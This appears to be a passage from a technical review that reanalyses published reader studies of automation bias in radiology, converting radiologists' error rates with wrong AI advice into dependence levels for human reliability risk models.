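The standard reference is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. They used the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), in which grades 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The first 10 mammograms were for training and came with correct suggestions. Of the next 40, 12 came with a wrong one.

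| Radiologists | Accuracy, correct advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | *d* from the ratio | *d* from the raw difference | *d* if unaided error is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The obvious conversion is 1 minus the ratio of the two accuracies. Rounding the result to the nearest level puts the two more experienced groups at high dependence and the inexperienced group just over the cut-off for complete dependence.

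All three values are probably too high, because nobody in the experiment read mammograms without advice, so the baseline comes from other mammograms on which the AI had suggested the right grade.

If the same radiologists, working unaided, would have misgraded 40% of the 12 mammograms, the very experienced group drops from high to moderate dependence and the inexperienced group from complete to high. The 40% is an assumption, but a plausible one, because readers had to give the exact grade and calling a 2 a 3 counted as an error. The very experienced group changes level at an unaided error rate of about 33%.

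A single unaided error rate for all three groups probably fits the very experienced readers poorly, since they should need the AI least. Using the raw difference in accuracy avoids picking a rate, but assumes that correct advice influences readers as much as wrong advice. It implies unaided error rates of 51%, 43% and 28%, which fall with experience, as expected, and it puts the very experienced group back at high dependence, with a *d* of 0.37. Without unaided readings, the results support only a rating of "moderate or high" for that group.

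A conditional HEP of 0.80 for the inexperienced radiologists means that they gave the wrong grade 80% of the time, not that they missed 80% of cancers. Some wrong grades change nothing for the patient. The published comparison between experience groups concerns suggestions that were too high, and grades that are too high cause false alarms. On a score of how far the AI biased their grades upward, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. To estimate missed cancers, an analyst would need separate results for the mammograms where the planted grade made a cancer look harmless, and experience may protect radiologists less in those cases.

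The training set may also have mattered, because ten correct suggestions in a row gave readers good reason to trust the tool before they faced a 30% error rate without warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies simulated reading experiments in general as "signals", evidence that can suggest a hypothesis but cannot establish the size of an effect.

### The same cases with right and wrong advice

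Giving some readers correct advice on a case and others wrong advice on the same case removes part of the baseline problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used this design with 20 radiology residents and 15 invented patients. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Every resident saw each case once, with the version set by random assignment, then gave a BI-RADS grade and chose a management plan such as biopsy or annual screening.

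Early-stage residents were in their first three years. Advanced residents were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a breast imaging rotation.

| Residents and task | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | *d* from the ratio | *d* from the raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all plans | 58 of 75 | 34 of 75 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Advanced, all plans | 68 of 75 | 67 of 75 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
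| Early-stage, plans for cancers | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Advanced, plans for cancers | 22 of 25 | 24 of 25 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Early-stage, grades for cancers | 11 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

There was still no unaided arm, so both columns give only proxies for *d*. This hardly matters for the advanced residents, because wrong advice barely changed their plans. For the early-stage residents, 0.41 means high dependence, while 0.32 is almost exactly on the border between moderate and high. Pooling all 20 residents gives a ratio-based *d* of 0.20, or moderate dependence, which describes neither group.

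The raw-difference shortcut fails in the last row. It implies that early-stage residents would grade only 22% of the cancers correctly on their own, but they could do better by guessing, since the study scored grades in three groups (benign, intermediate and malignant). Perhaps wrong advice influenced the residents more than correct advice did, or perhaps 25 readings per version are too few.

When residents in this study gave the right grade despite wrong advice, they still chose a plan that followed the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of readings (18 of 93, based on the published totals). The study recorded no plan before the estimate appeared, so this figure is not a revision rate. It also excludes the 57 readings in which residents got the grade wrong, where the advice probably did most of the damage. With those readings included, the conditional HEP for management plans is higher, at 49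 of 150 readings, or 33%.

The paper contrasts the 19.4% with 4.3% for the opposite pattern, a wrong grade with a right plan, and concludes that residents defer to the AI more readily on plans than on grades. The 4.3% is inconsistent with the study's own totals. With wrong advice, residents got 93 grades and 101 plans right, so readings with only the plan right must outnumber readings with only the grade right by eight. If at least 18 readings had only the grade right, then at least 26 of the 150, or 17%, had only the plan right. Wrong advice did harm plans slightly more than grades overall, with a ratio-based *d* of 0.20 against 0.15, but the gap is much smaller than 19.4% against 4.3% suggests.

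The advanced residents' near-zero *d* is also somewhat doubtful. The planted estimates were far from the truth, and these residents noticed. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents. A subtler error might have fooled more of them. The residents also read written descriptions of the findings instead of searching images, so the experiment couldn't test whether a low AI risk estimate would make them stop searching.

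### Unaided decisions as the baseline

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI tool. For cases the AI got wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw the wrong prediction. That gives *k* = 0.38, *C* = 0.50 and *d* = 0.19, which is moderate dependence.

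The errors came from a trained model, so they were not strictly planted. However, the researchers controlled how often clinicians saw them by drawing three of the six AI-assisted cases from a group in which the model had been wrong about at least one cause. Selecting cases this way preserves the link between errors and difficulty, since these are cases the model got wrong. That is not a problem here, because the 62% comes from the same group of decisions.

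Two details suggest that 0.19 is slightly low. About 11% of the predictions in the "wrong" group were correct, because the researchers were imitating an imperfect filter for bad predictions. The clinicians also always did the unaided cases first, so practice may have helped them by the time they used the AI. Even so, this *d* is far below the values for inexperienced radiologists grading mammograms. The experiments differed in task, clinicians and how the tool displayed its advice, and neither shows which difference matters most.

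In the same study, the tool withheld its wrong predictions from 134 of the clinicians and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment than clinicians working with no AI did. They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong. Readers who know that an AI has withheld its opinion are not unaided, so error rates from that condition should not serve as the basic HEP when measuring *k*.

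### Advice before or after a first reading

In the planted-error experiments described so far, readers saw the AI's advice before they answered. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, tested both orders. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in three phases at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the areas that most influenced the AI's output. In 30% of the cases, the researchers secretly shifted the AI's suggested grade by one category.

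When the suggestion came first, radiologists followed the shifted grade in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came after a first reading, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Committing to an answer first seems to have made almost no difference, although the two rates count different things and neither is a value of *d*.

The denominator of 180 seems to include every reading of a shifted case, even those in which the radiologist was wrong from the start. Thirty per cent of 200 cases is 60, so six readers make 360 readings of shifted cases, or 180 in each of the two conditions. The results by experience fit this. The least experienced pair had rates of 41.7% and 38.3%, and the most experienced pair had rates of 30.0% and 28.3%. These are 25, 23, 18 and 17 out of 60, and two readers would contribute 60 readings to each condition if no reading was excluded.

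The denominator of the revision rate should include only the readings that were correct at first. Unaided accuracy on the unshifted cases was 86.2%. If accuracy was similar on the shifted cases, about 155 of the 180 first readings were correct and the revision rate was 61/155, or 39%. *d* is also 0.39 if no wrong first answer improved, and 0.36 if a fifth of them did.

For the suggestion-first readings, the conversion depends on which errors the 65 includes. If it includes every wrong answer on those cases, even those the radiologists would have given alone, then *C* is 0.36, and adjusting for an unaided error rate of 13.8% gives a *d* of 0.26. If it includes only errors that the AI caused, *d* is 65/155, or 0.42. The second column applies the same arithmetic to the heatmap phase, in which the counts were 32 and 31 of 180.

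| Order of advice, and what the count contains | *d* without heatmaps | *d* with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first, count has all wrong answers | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Suggestion first, count has only AI-caused errors | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Suggestion after a first reading | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Reading first either helps slightly (0.39 against 0.42) or hurts (0.39 against 0.26), depending on which row is correct. The first phase of the experiment collected the radiologists' unaided answers on the shifted cases, which would settle the question.

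Some of the shifted suggestions may have been correct, because the researchers shifted the AI's own output and could have corrected it where it was already one grade off. The unshifted 70% would also contain the AI's ordinary mistakes. Both effects make the contrast between right and wrong advice less clear.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI output, and says this is the protection against anchoring that takes the least effort. His own experiment neither supports nor refutes this advice, though it may well be good.

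*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a radiologist who has already given an answer. Ten residents graded 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw the images again, along with their own first grades and the output of a real AI. They changed the grade in 216 of 2,230 readings, or 9.7%. This rate is hard to compare with the 39% because it covers both correct and incorrect AI output, and many of the readings may have given the residents no reason to change their grade. The study also had no control group that looked twice without AI, as Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge.

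The choice of denominator causes problems in other studies too. Rosbach and colleagues report a seemingly low automation bias rate of 7%. Like a revision rate, it counts correct answers that became wrong after wrong advice, but it divides them by all AI-assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right. An analyst who used 0.07 as *d* would be using a number that falls whenever the AI improves, even if readers remain just as likely to follow wrong advice.

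The weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues describe as a common way to quantify anchoring, is another measure to be wary of. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advised one that the person moves, so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. It resembles *d*, but the distance is on the answer scale, and moving along that scale need not cause any errors. Suppose a pathologist has to say whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, the AI wrongly says 15%, and the pathologist always moves halfway to the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. A first estimate of 45% becomes 30%, and the answer is still right, but a first estimate of 30% becomes 22.5%, and the answer is now wrong.

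### Heatmaps and other explanations

In the Milan experiment, heatmaps roughly halved the number of biased readings. There are good reasons not to take this result at face value, but if it holds, an explanation of this kind lowers dependence by about one level, from high to moderate or from moderate to low.

The heatmap phase came last for every reader. By then the radiologists had read each mammogram twice and worked through 200 AI suggestions, 60 of which the researchers had altered. They may have become better at reading these cases or learned to distrust the tool, and either change would reduce errors in the last phase even without heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope calls the study fully crossed, which means that every reader read every case under every condition, but this design does not control for the order of the conditions. Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effect of the heatmaps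 from the effect of order, because readers saw heatmaps only in the last phase. To separate them, half the readers would have had to see the heatmaps before the plain suggestions.

The adjusted results are also weaker than the raw ones. For suggestion-first readings, the odds ratio is 0.56 in the researchers' model and 0.38 in the raw counts. With the adjusted ratio, radiologists would have followed the wrong grade in about 24% of readings with heatmaps, instead of 18%.

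Planting the errors may have made the heatmaps look more useful than they would be with real errors. The researchers altered the suggested grade, but the heatmap presumably still came from the AI's original analysis. A radiologist could see a raised grade beside a heatmap with little in it, or a lowered grade beside a bright spot, and become suspicious. When a real tool makes a mistake, the grade and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

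Results from other studies with heatmaps are mixed. Dratsch and colleagues' interface also had a heatmap, as the screenshots in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show, yet the inexperienced radiologists got only a fifth of the misleading cases right. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with real AI errors in which less experienced pathologists followed wrong predictions even though the screen offered a heatmap and labelled the predictions as low-confidence. Pesapane himself warns residents that a heatmap shows which parts of the image the AI relied on but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

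The effect of written explanations seems to depend on their format. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats for language-model advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists were more likely to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice when it came with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses may have had the opposite effect by keeping their attention on the listed options when none fitted. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

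An analyst therefore has little basis for lowering *d* by a standard amount when a tool provides explanations. The value measured without explanations is the better starting point until someone has tested that tool's explanations on its own errors, with the order of conditions randomized.

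## Experiments with errors made by real tools

Researchers can plant errors on randomly chosen cases, but a real tool tends to fail on cases that radiologists also find hard. Their error rate with the tool therefore includes errors they would have made without it, as well as errors it caused. Separating the two requires unaided readings of the same cases.

The unaided readings can come from a second group of readers, who may be more or less skilled than the first, or from the same readers on another occasion. If the same readers do both rounds, they may remember some cases, and the order of the rounds matters, as it did for the heatmaps. As before, the values of *d* below are new conversions from published figures.

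### Twenty cancers that a tool missed

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) set out to estimate the probability that a reader fails given that the software has failed, which is effectively *C*. They needed it for a reliability model that some of them had published a year earlier.

The software was the R2 ImageChecker, an early computer-aided detection (CAD) tool, which marks suspicious areas of a mammogram and leaves the interpretation to the reader. A British trial of the tool had included only about 16 cancers that it missed, too few for the purpose. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases with 30 cancers, deliberately including 20 that the tool had missed. It had marked only harmless areas on 11 of these and nothing on the other nine.

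Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the new cases with the tool's marks. The researchers did not tell them that the tool would do much worse than before, and some did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the usual proportion of cancers. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer marks seemed distracting.

Average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers using the same tool in the trial. The researchers could not tell from these results whether the tool had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without the tool. Their average sensitivity was 68%.

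| Cancers missed by the tool | Found without the tool | Found with the tool | *k* | *C* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks at all (9) | 46% | 21% | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Marks only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| All 20, weighted by number | 57% | 39% | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Dependence is high for the unmarked cancers, moderate for the wrongly marked ones, and almost exactly on the border between the two levels for all 20 cancers together.

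Without the second group of readers, an analyst would have had to compare the 20 missed cancers with the ten that the tool marked correctly. Readers with the tool found 81% of those ten. The ratio of accuracies would give a *d* of 0.52 and the raw difference would give 0.42, both well inside the high range. Both values are too large because the correctly marked cancers were much easier to find. Unaided readers found 90% of them, but only 57% of the cancers the tool missed.

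The British trial shows a similar gap in difficulty. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its 60 cancers, which 50 readers had read both with and without the tool. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the unaided readers missed it. The tool marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers correctly but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. (Another table in the paper has 45 correctly marked cancers in total instead of 41, so the split is approximate.)

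Unaided readers found 90% of the easy cancers and 31% of the difficult ones. If the tool's misses were random within each group, they would find about 56% of the cancers it missed and 84% of those it marked, close to the 57% and 90% from the later case set. They found 75% of all 60 cancers, and the drop to 56% for those the tool missed gives a *d* of 0.26 for shared difficulty alone. Combining that with the influence of 0.32 from the other experiment gives a total *d* of about 0.50, THERP's value for high dependence. The 0.26 and 0.32 come from different cancers, so the total is only a rough guide.

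### How firm the 2004 values are

The two groups of readers in the 2004 experiment may have differed in more than their access to the tool. Twelve of the 20 who used it were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who did not. The researchers could not assign readers to groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results.

The readers with the tool also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers, 81% against 90% for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a correct mark should help, so these readers may have been less likely to recall patients for a reason unrelated to the tool's errors. If that reduced the number of cancers they found by a tenth in every group, *d* falls to 0.49 for the unmarked cancers and 0.11 for the wrongly marked ones. Both stay at the same level, but the value for all 20 cancers drops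 to 0.25, which is moderate.

The researchers also classed six of the 30 cancers as probably undetectable by mammography, based on comments from six senior readers who looked at the cancers again knowing where each one was. The tool had missed all six of these cancers. Without them, *d* is 0.39 for unmarked cancers, 0.18 for wrongly marked ones and 0.24 for both together.

"Undetectable" may be too strong a word. The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled these six patients in roughly 45% of readings, and readers with the tool in roughly 19%. Perhaps some of the tumours were visible, or perhaps the readers recalled these patients because of something other than the tumour. An analyst can leave such cancers out of *C* only if the risk model's miss rate for the AI also leaves them out.

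The split by type of error is therefore more robust than the combined figure. Every version of the calculation gives high dependence for unmarked cancers and moderate dependence for wrongly marked ones. This does not prove that a false mark elsewhere on the image protects readers, because the unmarked cancers were also harder to detect. Unaided readers missed 54% of them, compared with 34% of the wrongly marked ones, and a reader who is unsure about a faint shadow is probably easier to sway.

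### Why readers passed over unmarked cancers

Readers with the tool recalled about half as many of the images it left unmarked as readers without it did, whether or not the images contained cancer. The recall rate fell from 46% to 21% for cancers and from 12% to 6% for healthy cases. Readers with the tool seem to have taken the absence of marks as evidence that the patient was well.

The readers' experience gave them reason to treat an unmarked image as probably healthy. In an earlier evaluation, the tool placed an average of about two marks per case, so an image without any was unusual. In each 60-case set of the British trial, 6 to 11 unmarked images were healthy and only one or two showed cancer. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked images showed cancer, and the readers had no warning of the change. The paper reports that the tool's specificity was 27%, about the same as in the trial,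 but its table shows no marks on 18 of the 30 healthy cases, which is 60%.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for why readers missed tumours that the tool had not marked. Readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly and never seen the tumour. Or they may have seen something doubtful and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, even though the tool's makers did not design it for judging findings. The instructions told readers to examine the films before looking at the tool's output. If readers followed these instructions, the second explanation is more plausible, and examining the films first did not protect them very well.

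An eye-tracking experiment comes closer to separating these explanations. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten British screening readers as they read 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

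Accounts of the study differ on a second result, a drop in average fixation length from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the cancers the AI missed, and Pesapane also writes that readers dwelled for less time on those cancers. The researchers' abstract reports it for the AI's false positives. A passage from the full paper, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, matches the abstract, describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive prompts. So readers looked around less often when the AI had missed a cancer, and moved on sooner when it had marked a healthy case.

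The drop in eye fixations looks too small to explain why the readers missed the cancers, although Pesapane thinks the eye-tracking data do explain it. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second and found 45% fewer cancers. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for images without marks, the difference is less than one fixation. It could still matter if the missing fixation would have landed on the tumour. To find out, researchers would have to compare readers who looked at the tumour and dismissed it with readers who never looked at it.

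Gaze also depends on the image. *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty* (Jiang, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of 20 readers on mammograms sorted by difficulty for radiologists and for an AI. Fixations were longest on images hard for both and shortest on images easy for both. Comparing gaze between an AI's failures and its successes would therefore mix the effect of shared difficulty with the AI's influence on readers, just as comparing error rates does. Taib and colleagues avoided this by comparing the same images with and without AI.

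### The same conditional error from two different baselines

The earlier worked example used the median accuracies that Taib and colleagues reported, so *k* is 0.29, *C* is 0.61 and *d* is 0.45, which is high dependence.

*C* was also 0.61 for the 20 missed cancers in the 2004 experiment, which used an older tool, other readers and other cancers. But the older tool's influence was smaller, at 0.32, because the 2004 cancers were harder, with an unaided miss rate of 0.43. The aided results alone would suggest that the two tools had misled their readers equally.

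The value of 0.45 is calculated from medians, and the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio of the pooled results. Each reader also had only 14 cancers, so 71% is 10 cancers and 39% is halfway between 5 and 6. An analyst should prefer the pooled counts where they are available.

The other qualification is that the AI round always came second. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the same fixed order, with double reading without AI, then with AI six weeks later. A change unrelated to AI, such as readers becoming stricter about whom to recall, would look like an effect of the AI.

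The results for the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked are weak evidence of such a change. Median specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, so false recalls fell from 79% to 61%. Readers using the AI recalled fewer patients both when it had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. If they had become stricter about all recalls, by just enough to explain the fall in false recalls, the same change in the odds of a recall would have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. The remaining fall, from 51% to 39%, corresponds to a *d* of only 0.23, or moderate dependence.

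That calculation assumes the whole shift came from the second round itself. If having an AI made the readers stricter, the shift belongs in *d* and 0.45 stands. A control group reading the set twice without AI would have shown whether the second round or the AI caused the shift.

### False aneurysms and the choice of outcome

The aneurysm study mentioned earlier handled the order of reading better. In each of two sessions, at least four weeks apart, the readers read half of the 20 scans with AI and the other half without it, so neither condition always came first. The study also used real errors, which a commercial tool had made during routine work at a German outpatient practice. The tool had marked loops and other harmless features of the arteries, and a neuroradiologist picked ten scans with such marks.

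*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports two outcomes for the false marks: the reader's rating, on a four-point scale, of how likely an aneurysm was, and the follow-up the reader recommended. The follow-up could be another MRI scan or an angiogram, an invasive X-ray examination in which a doctor threads a catheter into the arteries. Each group of three readers made 30 readings under each condition. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is without AI and the second is with the false mark.

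| Readers | Rated "certainly not present" | *d* | No follow-up | *d* | No angiogram | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19, then 7 | 0.63 | 20, then 8 | 0.60 | 29, then 29 | 0.00 |
| Moderately experienced | 18, then 14 | 0.22 | 19, then 18 | 0.05 | 26, then 27 | −0.04 |
| Very experienced | 19, then 19 | 0.00 | 19, then 21 | −0.11 | 27, then 27 | 0.00 |

For the moderately experienced readers, who were board-certified radiologists, dependence is moderate if the error is failing to dismiss the false mark, but low if the error is ordering unnecessary follow-up. They became less sure that the vessel was normal but hardly ever acted on the doubt. For the inexperienced readers, dependence is high on both measures, but zero if only unnecessary angiograms count as harm. The false marks led them to order 12 more MRI scans and no more angiograms.

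The ratings are the most sensitive of the three measures because even a small shift counts as being misled. A reader who moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" is counted, although that reader still doesn't believe there is an aneurysm. This makes the rating a good measure for a psychologist studying influence, but a risk analyst should use the outcome that matches the harm in the model, which for most hospitals will be the follow-up.

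Follow-up may depend on the AI more in a clinic than it did in the experiment. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when a report mentions a positive AI finding. Neither pressure applies to a reader filling in a research form, so the 0.05 for the middle group could be too low for practice.

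The paper also gives specificity per patient, which was 0.79 both with and without AI. Both values cover all the scans, including those where the AI made no mistake, so neither is an error rate on AI-wrong cases. Converting them would give zero dependence for the nine readers as a whole, but on the false marks alone, the readers' correct dismissals fell from 56 to 40 out of 90, a *d* of 0.29.

A similar problem occurs in mammography, where a harmless spot can lead a reader to recall a woman whose cancer is elsewhere. Most studies count that recall as a success. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) checked the paper forms from the British trial to see what readers had marked. About 13.5% of the recalls of women with less obvious cancers were for the wrong feature. Such a recall may not lead to a diagnosis, because the follow-up begins in the wrong place.

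Unaided readers in those data failed to recall the patient in 33% of readings, but failed to identify the cancer in 42%, so *k* depends on how a miss is defined. The effect on *d* may be smaller. In the 2004 experiment, readers recalled healthy unmarked cases 12% of the time without the tool and 6% with it. If they recalled unmarked cancers for irrelevant features at the same rates, *d* for finding the tumour would be 0.59 instead of 0.54, which is still high.

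### Missed cancers and false alarms

In the mammography experiments, *d* is large and positive when the tool misses a cancer, and negative when it marks a healthy case, where reading improved despite the false mark.

| Readers and outcome | Error without AI | Error with a false mark | *d* | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, false recalls | 79% | 61% | −0.83 | 23% |
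| Alberdi and colleagues (2004), false recalls | 13% | 8% | −0.06 | 38% |
| Very experienced aneurysm readers, follow-up | 37% | 30% | −0.11 | 18% |

The *d* of −0.83 is large mostly because the starting accuracy was low. The median reader correctly cleared three of the 14 healthy cases without AI and between five and six with it, so the gain of two or three cases is divided by only three. The last column gives the share of the original errors that disappeared. By that measure the order changes, and the 2004 result is the largest of the three. Negative values of *d* are therefore a poor way to compare studies with different baselines.

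It is also doubtful that false marks made readers more accurate. The aneurysm result rests on two readings out of 30. The 2004 result was not statistically significant and came from comparing two groups of people. In the eye-tracking study, false recalls may have fallen because the AI round came second.

The AI's "wrong" advice in that study may also have been partly right. The system displayed any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, and the researchers counted a mark on a healthy case as a false positive. AuntMinnie describes one such case, where the AI showed two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area there without AI, and only two did with it. A radiologist already worried about a shadow may well find a score of 35 reassuring. For that reader the AI's advice was useful, and counting it as an AI failure would misclassify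 the benefit.

A model that replaces the negative value with zero would predict false recalls in 79% of these cases, but readers made them in 61%. This overestimate is cautious as long as the model covers only false alarms.

False marks had more effect on the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study than on the readers in the British trial. Training may explain part of the difference, because only the British readers had learned to expect false marks. Before the British trial, the organisers told readers how often the CAD tool placed marks and showed them examples of inappropriate ones. Before the aneurysm study, the researchers showed readers five correct marks to build trust and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

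In a 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues found that a false mark made even the trained readers more likely to mistake the harmless feature under it for cancer. They could still make fewer false recalls overall if they became less suspicious of everything the tool left unmarked. A count of recalled patients combines these two effects.

Taib and colleagues suggest that makers of AI should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. That fits the mammography results, although median reading time in their study rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A risk model therefore needs separate dependence levels for missed disease and false alarms. Nobody tested the aneurysm readers on aneurysms that the AI had missed, and many of them said they trusted the software to be sensitive, so their *d* for false marks gives no basis for estimating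 *d* for missed aneurysms.

### Whether skill protects readers

In the aneurysm study, *d* falls steadily with experience, and the planted-error experiments suggest the same trend. But the readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience, and their *d* for missed cancers was still 0.45. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser writes that experienced readers judge false marks well but are vulnerable when the AI misses a cancer. One reason might be that a false mark gives the reader a specific spot to check, where a neuroradiologist can recognise a loop in an artery. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has no such spot to examine.

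However, the study had no inexperienced group, so it cannot show that skill fails to protect against missed cancers. Novices might have had a *d* of 0.7. Experience did help with cancers in the planted-error experiment on written cases, but the residents in that experiment did not have to find the cancer in an image.

The reanalysis of the British trial suggests that a CAD tool can harm the best readers most. The original trial found no significant effect of the tool on sensitivity or specificity. But readers gave different decisions on the same case with and without the tool about 28% of the time, so gains and losses could have cancelled out.

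Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader's skill by adding unaided sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, which gives 0 for a reader who recalls patients at random and 1 for a perfect reader. They modelled how the tool's effect varied with the reader's skill and the cancer's difficulty. For the 44 less skilled readers, the tool raised sensitivity on the 45 easy cancers by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257).

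Without the tool, those six readers had found the difficult cancers in 36 of 89 readings, a rate of 0.404. A drop of 0.145 from that rate gives a *d* of about 0.36, which is high dependence. Even if the unaided rate were known exactly, the interval for *d* would range from low to high dependence.

The value of 0.36 is for 15 difficult cancers, four of which the tool had marked correctly. When Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the cancers by whether the tool had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group. The value is therefore only loosely comparable with the other values for AI-wrong cases.

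The larger worry is that luck could explain much of the drop. The researchers picked the six best readers by their unaided scores, and people chosen for a high score once tend to do worse the next time, with or without the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence because the link between skill scores and sensitivity was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but that is weak evidence. On the difficult cancers, the six had an unaided sensitivity of 40%, against 29% for the other 44. If that lead was all luck, losing it would account for 11 of the 14.5 percentage points in the drop. The researchers also chose the dividing lines between skilled and less skilled readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after looking at a plot of the tool's estimated effect, so the confidence interval is too narrow.

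The 2008 analysis of the same trial reduced the problem by calculating each reader's skill from their combined readings with and without the tool. It found that a correct mark on a subtle cancer helped the less accurate readers most, which supports the milder half of the claim.

Some of the rest may be arithmetic, because readers can lose only the cancers they would otherwise have found. If wrong advice had a *d* of 0.36 for every reader, the six best readers would lose 14.5 percentage points of sensitivity on the difficult cancers and the other 44 would lose about 10.5. Skilled readers can therefore lose more sensitivity without being easier to mislead. In this example, the six best would still find 26% of the difficult cancers, against 19% for the others.

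Experience is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a lower dependence level for false alarms, ideally backed by a study of similar readers. For cancers that the AI misses, the evidence from real tools doesn't yet justify giving consultants a lower level than residents. Any advantage consultants have should enter the model through *k*.

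## How uncertain a level is when few AI-wrong cases were read

The eye-tracking experiment gave a *d* of 0.45 for missed cancers, which is high dependence. Ten readers judged 14 cancers that the AI had missed, so the value comes from 140 readings with AI and another 140 without. These readings are not independent, because they cover the same 14 cancers. If four of the tumours happened to be unusually faint, all ten readers would struggle with them, which would affect 40 readings with AI and 40 without.

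The intervals, sample sizes and probabilities for *d* below are new calculations from published results, since none of the reader studies reports them.

### Why 140 readings are not 140 observations

In a reader study, all the readings of one case form a cluster, the statistical term for a group of related measurements. According to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, the effective sample size is close to the number of individual measurements if members of a cluster are no more alike than members of different clusters. If all the members of a cluster are identical, the effective sample size is the number of clusters, which here would be 14.

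The within-case correlation, *ρ*, measures where a study lies between these extremes. It is 0 if knowing that one reader missed a cancer says nothing about whether the next reader will, and 1 if readers always succeed or fail together. The formula in *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the factor by which clustering inflates the required sample. Dividing the number of readings by that factor gives

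effective sample size = readings/(1 + (readers per case − 1) × *ρ*)

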